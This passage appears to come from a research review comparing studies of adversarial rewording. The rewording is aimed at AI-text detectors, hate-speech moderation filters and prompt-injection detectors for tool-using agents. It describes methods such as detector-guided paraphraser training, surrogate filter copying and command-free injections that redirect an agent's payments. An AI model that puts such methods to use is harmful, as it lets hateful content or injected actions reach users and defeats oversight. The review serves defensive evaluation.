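Here x is the original text, y is the rewrite, and P(y) is the detector's probability that y is AI-written. E is the average over texts and rewrites. KL measures how far the paraphraser has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets how heavily to penalise that change. BERTScore is an automatic similarity measure on which identical texts score 1.

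A multiplier, λ, enforces the minimum. Each rewrite earns credit for evasion plus λ times its credit for similarity, with both measured relative to the group's average. After each round, the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ − 0.1 × (average BERTScore − 0.85))

If the latest rewrites have an average similarity of 0.80, λ rises by 0.005 and similarity gets slightly more weight in the next round. λ keeps rising while the average stays too low. Once the average is above 0.85, λ falls and evasion gets more weight.

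Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, against the MAGE detector and tested it on 1,600 AI-written texts. The table gives evasion rates against MAGE at two thresholds.

| Method | Average BERTScore | Evasion rate, threshold 0.5 | Evasion rate, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
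| Evasion-only training | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 on similarity | 0.834 | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 on similarity | 0.837 | 34.7% | 66.8% |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

Meeting the similarity requirement lowered the evasion rate by 17 percentage points at the 0.5 threshold, but by fewer than four at a 1% false positive rate, which is closer to how a university would use a detector. Even without rewriting, more AI-written texts evade detection at the 1% setting, so its threshold must be higher than 0.5. At 0.5, then, the detector must be flagging more than 1% of human texts.

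As Wang and colleagues expected, the effects of the fixed weights were hard to predict. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 halved the evasion rate at the 0.5 threshold but improved the average BERTScore by only 0.003.

Wang and colleagues also compared DEPO with Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser and a version of Cheng and colleagues' Adversarial Paraphrasing, and DEPO beat both. The second result is only weak evidence about Cheng and colleagues' own method, which uses the detector to choose every token. The version tested writes four complete paraphrases and picks one by its detector score, so the detector has much less influence on the text.

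DEPO's output transferred well to detectors that flag predictable text. It evaded Binoculars 92% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT 91% of the time, compared with 74% for plain paraphrases on both detectors. It evaded the RoBERTa detector 58% of the time, up from 32% for the original text.

### Whether the meaning survives

Raising DEPO's minimum BERTScore made its rewrites easier to detect. With a minimum of 0.80, the detector gave the rewrites an average AI probability of about 13%. The average rose to 29% at 0.85 and to 98% at 0.90, where evasion had practically disappeared. But plain paraphrases average only 0.854, so a minimum of 0.90 requires a rewrite to stay closer to the original than an ordinary paraphrase does. These results may show only that a rewriter can't evade the detector while keeping most of the wording, and evasion may still be compatible with keeping the meaning.

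BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. Sentence similarity is coarser because it compares one embedding of each whole text.

Wang and colleagues chose BERTScore because it falls more than Sentence-T5, a sentence-similarity measure, when a small change alters the meaning. They built 143 pairs of sentences in which one edit changed the logic, the conditions or who did what to whom. On average, BERTScore fell by 8.9% and Sentence-T5 by 3.9%. When the edit swapped people's roles, so that the person who gave something now received it, BERTScore fell by 6.1% and Sentence-T5 by only 0.5%.

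These results also show why a minimum BERTScore of 0.85 can't guarantee that meaning survives. One test sentence says that a vaccine worked in adults but not in children. The edited version says the reverse, yet the pair still scores 0.934, which is above the average for plain paraphrases. The minimum also applies only to the average score, so individual rewrites can fall far below it.

A low BERTScore does not prove that a text has lost its meaning. Wang and colleagues tested SilverSpeak, which replaces letters with look-alikes but leaves the words unchanged. Its average BERTScore was 0.34, yet a language-model judge rated its texts 4.62 out of 5 for equivalence with the originals. The same judge gave 4.94 to DEPO and 4.89 to evasion-only training, even though the latter failed the similarity requirement. Either the judge missed real differences or the requirement protected little that a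 reader would notice. Wang and colleagues set the minimum at a level that plain paraphrasing would pass and evasion-only training would fail, so meeting it is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than the label "constraint met" suggests.

The judge's scores did reflect serious damage. StealthRL's paraphrases scored 2.94, and in one example that Wang and colleagues print, the paraphraser reproduced only the first sentence of a short news item.

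Ranganath and Ramesh's measurements give the clearest case of similarity scores missing such losses. Their paraphrases scored high on sentence similarity (0.901) and BERTScore (0.868). Ranganath and Ramesh also used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text logically implies another, and took the lower of the scores for the two directions. The average was 0.316, compared with 0.967 for plain paraphrases. This test penalises omissions because a shortened text doesn't imply the parts that are missing. A language-model judge also rated the similarity of meaning lower, at 2.64 out of 5 compared with 4.06 for plain paraphrases. StealthRL's 97.6% evasion rate therefore includes many texts that a student couldn't hand in without fixing them first.

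The two papers' BERTScores aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues measured 0.613 for StealthRL's output, far below the 0.868 in Ranganath and Ramesh's paper, but the test texts differed. BERTScore also depends on the language model that supplies the embeddings, so the same score can mean different things in different studies.

An earlier run by Ranganath and Ramesh suggests that this kind of training can produce strong evasion without seriously damaging the prose. On the 1,000 AI-written texts they used to choose their settings, a paraphraser with the same reward weights got a quality rating of 4.10, and three detectors caught only 5% of its output at a 1% false positive rate. The quality rating in the final test was 2.51, though Ranganath and Ramesh warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

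DEPO's judge ratings support the same conclusion and are the best evidence so far that a trained paraphraser can evade a detector while keeping most of the content. But the ratings come from one judge model and cover 300 texts, and Wang and colleagues leave human assessment to future work. Small factual errors would matter most in technical writing, where David and Gervais report that their paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning even though sentence similarity stayed above 0.94.

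### Detectors trained against paraphrasers

Developers can respond by training detectors on paraphrases. *RADAR* (2023) trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other. A language model first continues the openings of human texts. The paraphraser rewords these continuations, and the detector trains on the human texts, the continuations and the paraphrases. Training alternates between the two models, so the detector keeps learning from paraphrases written to evade it.

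RADAR's record against plain paraphrasing is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing improved RADAR's detection, raising its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88. On RAID, another benchmark collection, Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing raised the evasion rate from 44% to 72% at a threshold of 0.5.

RADAR did comparatively well against paraphrasers trained on other detectors. The DEPO model trained against the MAGE detector raised the share of MAGE texts that evaded RADAR only from 28% to 36%. But those rates also use a threshold of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues found that RADAR caught 12% of unaltered MAGE texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the 0.5 threshold must flag far more than 1% of human writing.

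Wang and colleagues trained a second DEPO model on RAID texts with RADAR's score as the reward. It evaded RADAR 95.2% of the time at the 0.5 threshold and 96.4% at a 1% false positive rate, with an average BERTScore of 0.850. The same model evaded the MAGE detector only 19% of the time, while the DEPO model trained against the MAGE detector evaded it 86% of the time on RAID texts. So what a paraphraser learns from a detector's scores is at least partly specific to that detector.

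RADAR trains its detector against one paraphraser, so the detector has the same weakness as commercial detectors trained on known humanizers. A developer could add DEPO's output to the training data, but an attacker who can query the updated detector could then train a new paraphraser against it.

Training a detector on a narrow subject may help more. Wang and colleagues trained one on reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On later reviews, it caught more than 99% of the AI-written ones with a false positive rate below 1%. Rewriting by the first DEPO model, which had never trained against this detector, raised the evasion rate from 3% to 41%. But the detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.99, so a lower threshold should recover much of the loss. Nobody has reported how the detector performs against a paraphraser trained on its scores.

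Another defence uses an ordinary language model to paraphrase every submitted text, human or AI, before it reaches the detector. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this against its own attack, which uses the detector's weights to train a small rewriter that changes as little of the text as possible. Paraphrasing removes the rewriter's fine adjustments, and it cut the evasion rate to 20%.

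This defence may work less well against DEPO, which rewrites much more of the text. The detector must also classify the original as human-written or AI-written from a model's paraphrase alone. RADAR could barely do this in Zha and colleagues' benchmark, so the defence needs testing for false alarms on human-written text.

### How many detector answers it takes

All these methods require many detector scores. Cheng and colleagues' program uses up to 50 for each token, so a 200-token paraphrase can require up to 10,000, and each new text requires a new set.

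Once trained on detector scores, a paraphraser can rewrite any number of texts without querying the detector again. Ranganath and Ramesh trained on 10,000 texts, with eight rewrites of each in each of three passes, for a total of 240,000 rewrites scored by two detectors. DEPO used 1,000 texts with the same number of rewrites and passes, so it needed 24,000 scores, fewer than Cheng and colleagues' method may need for three short texts.

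Using the score only to choose among finished paraphrases takes less computation but is much less effective. Ranganath and Ramesh also tried writing four complete paraphrases of each text and keeping the one that the RoBERTa detector scored lowest, subject to a similarity check. This lowered the average share of texts caught to 21.7%, from 28.4% with plain paraphrasing.

Attackers usually work with a detector they can run themselves. RoBERTa, RADAR and the MAGE detector are all free to download, and scoring text with them takes only computing time. David and Gervais showed that attackers can also train against commercial services, but rate limits and outages restricted how much training data they could collect.

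## Rewording toxic speech to pass moderation filters

Rewording a toxic comment can remove its toxicity, whereas an AI-written essay is still AI-written after rewording. So when a moderation filter passes a reworded comment, the filter may have missed an insult, or the rewording may have removed it.

Rewording a toxic text can have three outcomes:

- The hostility stays explicit. Any reader can see that the text attacks someone, but the filter misses it because the wording is unfamiliar.
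- The hostility becomes implicit. The text insinuates, uses irony or presents a stereotype as fact, without any abusive words. Readers may disagree about whether it is toxic, and platforms may disagree about whether to allow it.
- The hostility disappears. The text may still criticise someone, but it no longer attacks them, and the filter is right to pass it.

Automated tests tend to count all three outcomes as evasions because they check only whether the filter's verdict changed and, sometimes, a similarity score. Their evasion rates are hard to interpret unless people have also read the rewritten texts.

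Filters can also misjudge meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested a sentence that objects to calling someone by a slang insult. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored its toxicity at 0.966 out of 1, presumably because the sentence contains the insult.

### Simulated hate campaigns

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested filters against someone who uses language models to produce hateful posts in bulk. They had six language models write about 34 groups of people, defined by traits such as religion, ethnicity and disability, and labelled the results by hand. The final dataset has 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

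The simulated attacks targeted three detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and TweetHate, an open model trained on Twitter posts. Before any rewording, the detectors missed 13%, 10% and 19% of the hateful texts, respectively. Judging by their precision and recall, they also flagged about 22%, 19% and 8% of the harmless ones. Those false positive rates are far above the 1% common in tests of AI-text detectors.

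The simulated attacker could see the detector's score but not its weights. Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged and tried five methods on them. Four of the methods find the words that affect the score most and alter them until the verdict changes. DeepWordBug misspells them, PWWS and TextFooler replace them with words of similar meaning, and TextBugger does both. In the fifth, a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, paraphrases the whole text.

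The table gives the range across the three detectors. The similarity scores compare embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, and the last column comes from human readers.

| Method | Evasion rate | Queries per text | Similarity | Still equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 73–78% | 82–126 | 0.79–0.87 | 76–88% |
| TextBugger | 78–85% | 131–194 | 0.89–0.92 | 85–100% |
| PWWS | 88–93% | 456–504 | 0.84–0.89 | 71–83% |
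| TextFooler | 97–98% | 207–329 | 0.87–0.90 | 73–93% |
| Paraphrase | 82–94% | 11–19 | 0.54–0.59 | 35–44% |

Replacing words worked best, probably because the detectors rely heavily on a few words. When Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time, the most influential were often names of groups or derogatory terms. The replacements don't always read well, though. One of the paper's example synonym swaps turns "trustworthy" into "assurance", which would make most sentences ungrammatical.

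### How many rewritten texts were still hateful

Three annotators read 30 rewritten texts for each method and detector. They counted a text as equally hateful only if it was still hateful and targeted the same group. This is stricter than checking whether the filter made a mistake, because a text that now attacks a different group fails the test even though it is still hateful.

TextFooler often failed the test by changing the name of the group. When Shen and colleagues stopped it from altering such words, its evasion rate fell to between 85% and 96%, but at least 95% of the texts stayed equally hateful. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the attack produces a text that evades the filter and stays equally hateful. By this estimate, the restriction made the attack more effective against all three detectors, raising its success rate against Perspective from 71% to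 81%.

For paraphrasing, the same calculation gives only 29% to 42%, compared with evasion rates of 82% to 94%. Most of the paraphrases were no longer hostile or were hostile toward a different target.

BLOOMZ-3B got no guidance from the detector, so the 11 to 19 queries per text suggest that the program kept producing new paraphrases until one passed. If so, only about 4% to 9% of individual paraphrases passed.

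Even a perfect filter could produce results like these. Suppose one paraphrase in 20 happens to lose its hostility. With up to 40 tries per text, 87% of texts would yield a paraphrase that passed (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>), after an average of about 17 queries. An automated test would measure an evasion rate of 87%, even though the filter had let nothing hateful through. The real filters did make mistakes, because annotators judged more than a third of the paraphrases to be as hateful as the originals.

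### The 2026 replication

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the attacks with the original 120 texts, another 120 from the same collection, and 120 from a new collection they generated. OpenAI had retired the moderation model used in the original study, so the researchers tested its successor.

The table compares the paraphrasing results. The replication's ranges cover all three sets of texts, except in the last column, where its figures come from the original 120 texts.

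| Detector | Evasion rate, original study | Evasion rate, replication | Queries, replication | Similarity, replication | Still equally hateful, original and replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82% | 80–85% | 18–20 | 0.45–0.55 | 35%, 30% |
| OpenAI moderation | 94% | 92% | 12–14 | 0.49–0.57 | 44%, 70% |
| TweetHate | 83% | 80–88% | 14–20 | 0.47–0.55 | 39%, 80% |

The evasion rates and query counts replicated well, but the human judgements are much less certain. Becker and colleagues checked only ten paraphrases per detector, so each one changes that detector's result by ten percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about Perspective, reporting in the text that four of the ten paraphrases were no longer hateful but implying in the table that six were. Across the three detectors, 18 of 30 paraphrases were just as hateful as the source texts, a higher share than in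 the original study. The difference could be due to chance, how strict the annotators were, or the paraphrases themselves.

Becker and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ-3B's paraphrases were less hostile partly because of the model's safety training. But Shen and colleagues had seen no refusals from BLOOMZ-3B, and a small model might also lose hostility because it paraphrases badly.

The replication also found a flaw in the original sample. For OpenAI's service, Shen and colleagues had selected texts that scored above 0.055 but counted any score below 0.37 as an evasion. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as evasions before any rewording. On the fresh sample from the same collection, evasion rates averaged about six percentage points lower across the methods.

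OpenAI's newer model seems somewhat harder to evade. On the original texts, the restricted version of TextFooler evaded it 83% of the time, compared with 96% for the older model. This is better evidence of improvement than the paraphrasing results, because the restricted attack rarely removes the hostility. But simple misspellings still evaded the newer model 71% of the time.

Safeguards in some language models have improved more than the filters have. In the new collection, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS wrote no hateful texts, even with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. But a small open model from Mistral wrote 1,253, more than any other model, so an attacker could use that model instead.

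### Copying the filter first

Altering words one by one takes hundreds of queries per text, and a platform might block an account that submits so many similar posts. Shen and colleagues therefore also simulated what they call a "stealthy" campaign, in which the attacker tunes each text on a surrogate:

- The attacker sends the real filter a large set of texts and records its answers. The main experiment used about 5,800.
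- The attacker trains a small language model, BERT or RoBERTa, to give the same answers.
- TextFooler alters each hateful text until the surrogate passes it, which takes hundreds of queries to the surrogate but none to the real filter.
- The attacker submits the finished text to the real filter once.

On texts kept out of training, the surrogates agreed with the real filters 93% to 96% of the time. The altered texts evaded the surrogates almost every time, but those tuned on the RoBERTa surrogates evaded the real filters only 33% to 50% of the time, and those tuned on the BERT surrogates only 21% to 38%. A surrogate can thus agree with a filter on nearly all ordinary texts and still make different mistakes on altered ones.

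Using the surrogate's weights to choose the changes raised the best evasion rate only from 50% to 51%. The size of the training set mattered more. The evasion rate against TweetHate was 23% with answers to only 100 texts and already about 47% with 4,000.

Shen and colleagues emphasise that each finished text needs only one query to the real filter. This count excludes the 5,800 queries used to build the surrogate, about as many as TextFooler would need to attack 18 to 28 texts directly. Copying the filter therefore saves queries only in a larger campaign. The test may also have favoured the attacker, because the 120 hateful texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and the surrogate had probably seen many of them.

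In the replication, evasion rates against the real filters ranged from 17% to 64%, depending on the filter, the surrogate, the sample and whether the attack used the surrogate's weights. Neither study reports whether people still found these texts hateful.

### Models that write implicit hostility

The methods in these campaigns aren't designed to produce implicit hostility, but earlier research had shown that language models can produce it. In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues released ToxiGen, a collection of about 250,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. Most of the toxic statements contain no slurs or swearing, because the researchers wanted to help developers train filters on subtler hostility. For some of them, a toxicity classifier's score guided GPT-3's choice of words as it wrote. This was an early form of the method that Cheng and colleagues later used to paraphrase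 AI-written text.

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to make a model's toxic replies harder for classifiers to detect. Implicitly toxic replies earned a higher reward than openly toxic or harmless ones. After this training, replies from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model evaded one toxicity classifier 90% of the time and a general-purpose OpenAI model used as a classifier 63% of the time.

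Both projects had models write new text. They show that implicit hostility can evade filters, but a paraphraser must also preserve the meaning of a particular message.

### Rewriting with several models

Sultana and colleagues came closer to that task in November 2025. They targeted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, each prompted to classify a text. The attacker saw only the verdict and used a language model in four roles. One instance explained why the text might be toxic, another turned the explanation into instructions, a third rewrote the text, and a fourth rated its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still flagged the result or the similarity was too low, the process repeated, for up to eight rounds.

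Sultana and colleagues tested 100 hateful or offensive tweets and 100 severely toxic comments, leaving out any that the target model had already misclassified. The tweets evaded GPT-4o 97% of the time and Llama-3-70B 99% of the time, while the comments evaded them 75% and 86% of the time. A simpler version, in which one model decided how to rewrite the text without separate explanations and instructions, did about as well or worse, with rates between 60% and 92%. An older attack that made fixed types of small changes succeeded at most about 1% of the time.

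The rewritten tweets also evaded a separate hate-speech classifier every time. The paper's examples suggest that this happened because the tweets were no longer hateful, rather than because the attack is very strong. In one example, a tweet still rates somebody out of ten, but a neutral word has replaced the insult. In another, an angry comment to a Wikipedia editor is still critical but no longer contains swearing. In both cases, the rewriting model was following instructions to remove the offensive language.

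Sultana and colleagues acknowledge this "neutralizing" effect but don't report how often it happened, so readers can't tell from the 97% evasion rate how often the reworded text still attacked someone.

The similarity ratings don't show whether the rewritten tweets stayed hostile, because texts without the original insult also received high ratings. GPT-4o gave its rewritten tweets an average of 8.6 out of 10, but their average embedding similarity was only 0.52, roughly the level of the paraphrases in Shen and colleagues' study. For Llama-3-70B, the rating was 7.7 and the embedding similarity just 0.10. Sultana and colleagues reasonably argue that embeddings are a poor guide, citing two sentences with opposite meanings that score 0.82.

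They also tested three defences on the rewritten tweets and comments:

- Flagging texts with unusually high perplexity missed at least 95% of them at a 1% false positive rate, because the rewritten texts read naturally.
- Asking a language model to spot manipulated texts caught about 5% at most, and it wrongly flagged 21% to 32% of the unmanipulated ones.
- Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the correct verdict for 8% at most. Sultana and colleagues explain that language models tend to tone down toxic text when they paraphrase it.

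They conclude that the attack is hard to defend against. But the defences may have passed many of the rewritten texts because those texts were no longer toxic, and these tests can't rule that out.

### What retraining recovers

Developers can train filters on the kinds of text that evade them. Hartvigsen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found that classifiers got better at detecting implicit toxicity after training on examples generated by the researchers' language models. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained two classifiers on 50,000 ToxiGen statements and tested them on 10,000 others, half of them toxic. BERT classified 82% correctly and RoBERTa 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

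These figures apply to unaltered statements. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then used the classifiers' weights to find word substitutions that would change their classifications. This attack succeeded on 69% of 7,400 ToxiGen statements against BERT and 61% against RoBERTa. The successes include harmless statements that the classifiers flagged after the substitutions, so the share of toxic statements that evaded detection could be higher or lower than these rates. They also report that such attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero, but this must refer only to the texts on which the attack succeeded.

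Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared two kinds of retraining with switching off the parts of the classifier that the attack exploits, which requires no retraining. On ToxiGen, retraining on additional data worked best. On Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, switching off a single part of RoBERTa restored 70 percentage points of accuracy on the altered comments, and this method matched or beat retraining on adversarial examples.

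The Jigsaw result is weak evidence of better protection against toxic text. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415 of the 7,400 comments, but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the successes were harmless comments that the attack made RoBERTa flag. A classifier that called everything harmless would get all of those comments right. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the same repair cut accuracy from 80% to 68%, even without an attack.

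Retraining on rewritten texts also depends on correct labels. In Shen and colleagues' study, more than half of the paraphrases that annotators read were no longer as hateful as the originals. A developer who labelled every successful paraphrase as hateful would teach the filter to flag some inoffensive comments. People would have to read the paraphrases first, and they may disagree about those that only imply hostility.

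## Adaptive rewording against prompt-injection detectors

A reworded hateful comment has to stay hateful, and a reworded prompt injection has to keep its effect on the agent. It succeeds only if the detector misses it and the agent then obeys it:

attack success rate = evasion rate × share of missed injections that the agent obeys

Suppose an injection evades a detector 10% of the time and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases, for an attack success rate of 6%. A reworded version might evade the detector 80% of the time but get the agent to act in only 15% of those cases. The evasion rate is eight times as high, but the attack success rate only doubles, to 12%.

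Getting past the detector and directing the agent often conflict. Softening a blunt command makes it harder for a detector to recognise, but also harder for an agent to follow. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *AutoDojo* when they tested PIGuard, an open classifier for prompt injections. They gave the rewriting model PIGuard's scores and told it whether each failed injection had been stopped by the detector or ignored by the agent. With this feedback, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating on passing the detector, which made its injections worse at directing the agent. They report single runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

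### How an adaptive test works

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates settings such as a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel-booking service, in which an agent uses tools to complete a user's task. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and software checks whether the agent achieved each one. The banking, Slack and travel suites have 57 user tasks and 389 pairs. A later benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer and more open-ended tasks involving code repositories, shopping and daily errands.

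AgentDojo's standard attack is static. It inserts the attacker's goal into one hand-written template, which developers of detectors can study in advance. An adaptive test replaces the template with a loop that has four parts:

- A proposer, usually a language model, writes a new version of the injection.
- The defended agent, with its detector running, works on tasks that involve reading the injected text.
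- A score records how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.
- A selection step keeps the best versions, and the proposer uses them to write the next one.

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to run this loop automatically, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer. The loop starts from existing attacks and runs for six rounds. In each round the proposer receives the five best versions so far, suggests why some worked better than others, and writes one new version. It has information about the general types of defence but not about which one the agent uses, and it has no access to the agent's reasoning or the detector's verdict.

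The score is the number of user tasks in which the injection worked. Ma and colleagues argue that a real attacker could often obtain this number. For example, an attacker who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, without learning how many attempts failed. The same injection also has to work for different users, because the attacker doesn't know what each user will ask the agent to do.

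The banking suite has 16 user tasks, so testing six versions of one injection over six rounds could take up to 96 runs of the agent, plus those needed to score the starting attacks.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Attack success in banking and Slack had levelled off by the sixth round, and most of the later gain came from travel. Attack success in travel also rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when the proposer's feedback included which user tasks an injection had worked on.

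### Attackers with more access or more time

Earlier studies gave the attacker more access to the model. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and bypassed them all, with attack success consistently above 50%. This is strong evidence that static tests are misleading, but it is only weak evidence about paraphrasing because, according to Ma and colleagues, the attacks were variants of GCG. That method uses a model's weights to choose tokens, and it usually produces strings of unrelated tokens that don't read like ordinary prose.

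*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) reports attacks on 12 defences using several methods, including a search in which a language model proposed changes to the attack. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules, and others change the agent's instructions or training. Four are detectors that classify text.

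The search had an attack success rate above 90% against three of these detectors: Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. Its rate against PIGuard was lower, at 71%. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so scores can help an attacker who has enough time to find wording that works against both the detector and the agent. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

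Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON, which checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. The attack success rate was 76% when the search used no information about MELON and 95% when it did.

These figures are for an attacker with few practical limits. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. They don't consider a day of computing on a GPU cluster a serious obstacle. For comparison, they note that a standard GCG attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a 20-token suffix.

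People found attacks that the automated search missed. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even under the strictest conditions. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. The group result counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, so it shows that working injections existed in every scenario, but not how likely one person would be to find them.

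Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector couldn't flag such texts out of context without raising many more false alarms.

### Comparing a document with and without a sentence

The detector that Liu and colleagues built, called CAD for context-aware detection, tries to supply the missing context. For each sentence, its classifier receives the sentence's own embedding, followed by the difference that the sentence makes to the embedding of the request and document:

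x<sub>j</sub> = [ φ(s<sub>j</sub>), φ(q + s) − φ(q + s without s<sub>j</sub>) ]

Here φ produces an embedding, q is the user's request, s is the document and s<sub>j</sub> is the sentence under examination. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a sentence about breakfast should shift the combined embedding in a way that's typical of reviews. A sentence about a bank transfer should shift it differently, even if the attacker words it politely.

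A document with 20 sentences needs 41 embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers: one of the request with the full document, 20 of the request with one sentence removed from the document, and 20 of the sentences alone. Even so, the agent took about as long with CAD as without it on both benchmarks, whereas DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections, more than doubled the average running time.

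Liu and colleagues tested whether the context helps. On AgentDojo, leaving out the user's request or the rest of the document made little difference. On AgentDyn, leaving out the request cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 36.7% to 28.3%. Leaving out the surrounding sentences cut it to 16.7%, because the detector removed too much harmless text.

AgentDojo may be a poor test of context because CAD's training data resembles it. A language model wrote the training documents, requests and malicious goals using examples from the same three suites that Liu and colleagues later used for testing. AgentDyn's tools and tasks were new to the detector.

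### What changed when the attacks adapted

Liu and colleagues compared CAD with other defences under AgentDojo's static attack and under AutoDojo. The table gives their results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. "Tasks" is the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, and the other columns give attack success rates, also as percentages.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks | Static | Adaptive | AgentDyn: tasks | Static | Adaptive |
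|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PromptLocate | 60.5 | 43.8 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| Segment | 57.1 | 53.8 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 32.0 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
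| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard and CAD both stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. PIGuard's failures were mostly in the banking suite, where 56% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared to 67% without any defence and 6% with CAD. The agent completed the same share of banking tasks with either detector as with none. CAD did worst in the Slack suite, where 14% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

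Liu and colleagues' AgentDojo results for PIGuard don't independently confirm Ma and colleagues' figures. The results for each suite match, and the overall rates differ only because Ma and colleagues pool all the test cases while Liu and colleagues average the three suites. The two papers also share authors, and both rely on AutoDojo.

CAD's advantage depends on the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 10.5% of the time against CAD and 4.8% against PIGuard. But the agent completed 51.6% of its tasks with CAD and only 33.8% with PIGuard.

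Adaptive attacks did worse than static ones against PromptLocate and Segment, two other tools that find and remove injected text. Ma and colleagues attribute similar reversals for other defences to the way AutoDojo rewrites injections. It can start from the static injection but must return new text, which tends to be subtler. Subtler wording helps against a detector that catches blunt commands, but if the detector already misses them, the rewording gains nothing and may make the agent less likely to obey. Adaptive attacks also did worse with no defence, succeeding 52.5% of the time compared with 59.6% for static attacks.

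This probably isn't the full explanation. Rewording lowered attack success by 7 percentage points without a defence, but by 23 points with PromptLocate and 31 with Segment. These tools may recognise the new wording more often than the old, or six rounds may have been too few to find a good rewrite. Attack success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the tools are no safer in practice, because a real attacker could go back to the static text, so the true attack success rates are at least 43.8% with PromptLocate and 53.8% with Segment.

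The AgentDyn results need more caution. Liu and colleagues measured an adaptive attack success rate of 35.1% with no defence, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 59.1% with the same agent model and number of rounds. Pooling the test cases instead of averaging the suites explains only about one percentage point of the gap. If the search worked less well in Liu and colleagues' experiment, CAD's 8.6% may be too low.

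### Injections that contain no command

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples from the banking suite, rewording defeated PIGuard. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which the attacker has altered to redirect the money. In the static attack, the bill contains an explicit command to the agent, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version presents the attacker's account as part of the bill's payment details. No sentence looks like a command, PIGuard removes nothing, and the agent pays the attacker.

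An injection may not always be detectable from its meaning. For example, a false payee on a bill has the same kind of meaning as a genuine one. To tell them apart, a detector would need to know who should be paid, and the text may not contain that information.

Attackers have this option only when the user lets outside content determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues grouped user tasks by how much each task left open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, 31% where the agent had to look up details such as an amount or a recipient, and 54% where the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

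The last figure comes from only 24 cases based on four user tasks. On AgentDyn, the pattern held for code repository and shopping tasks but not for daily errands, where the agent tended to read the same injected material whatever the user had asked.

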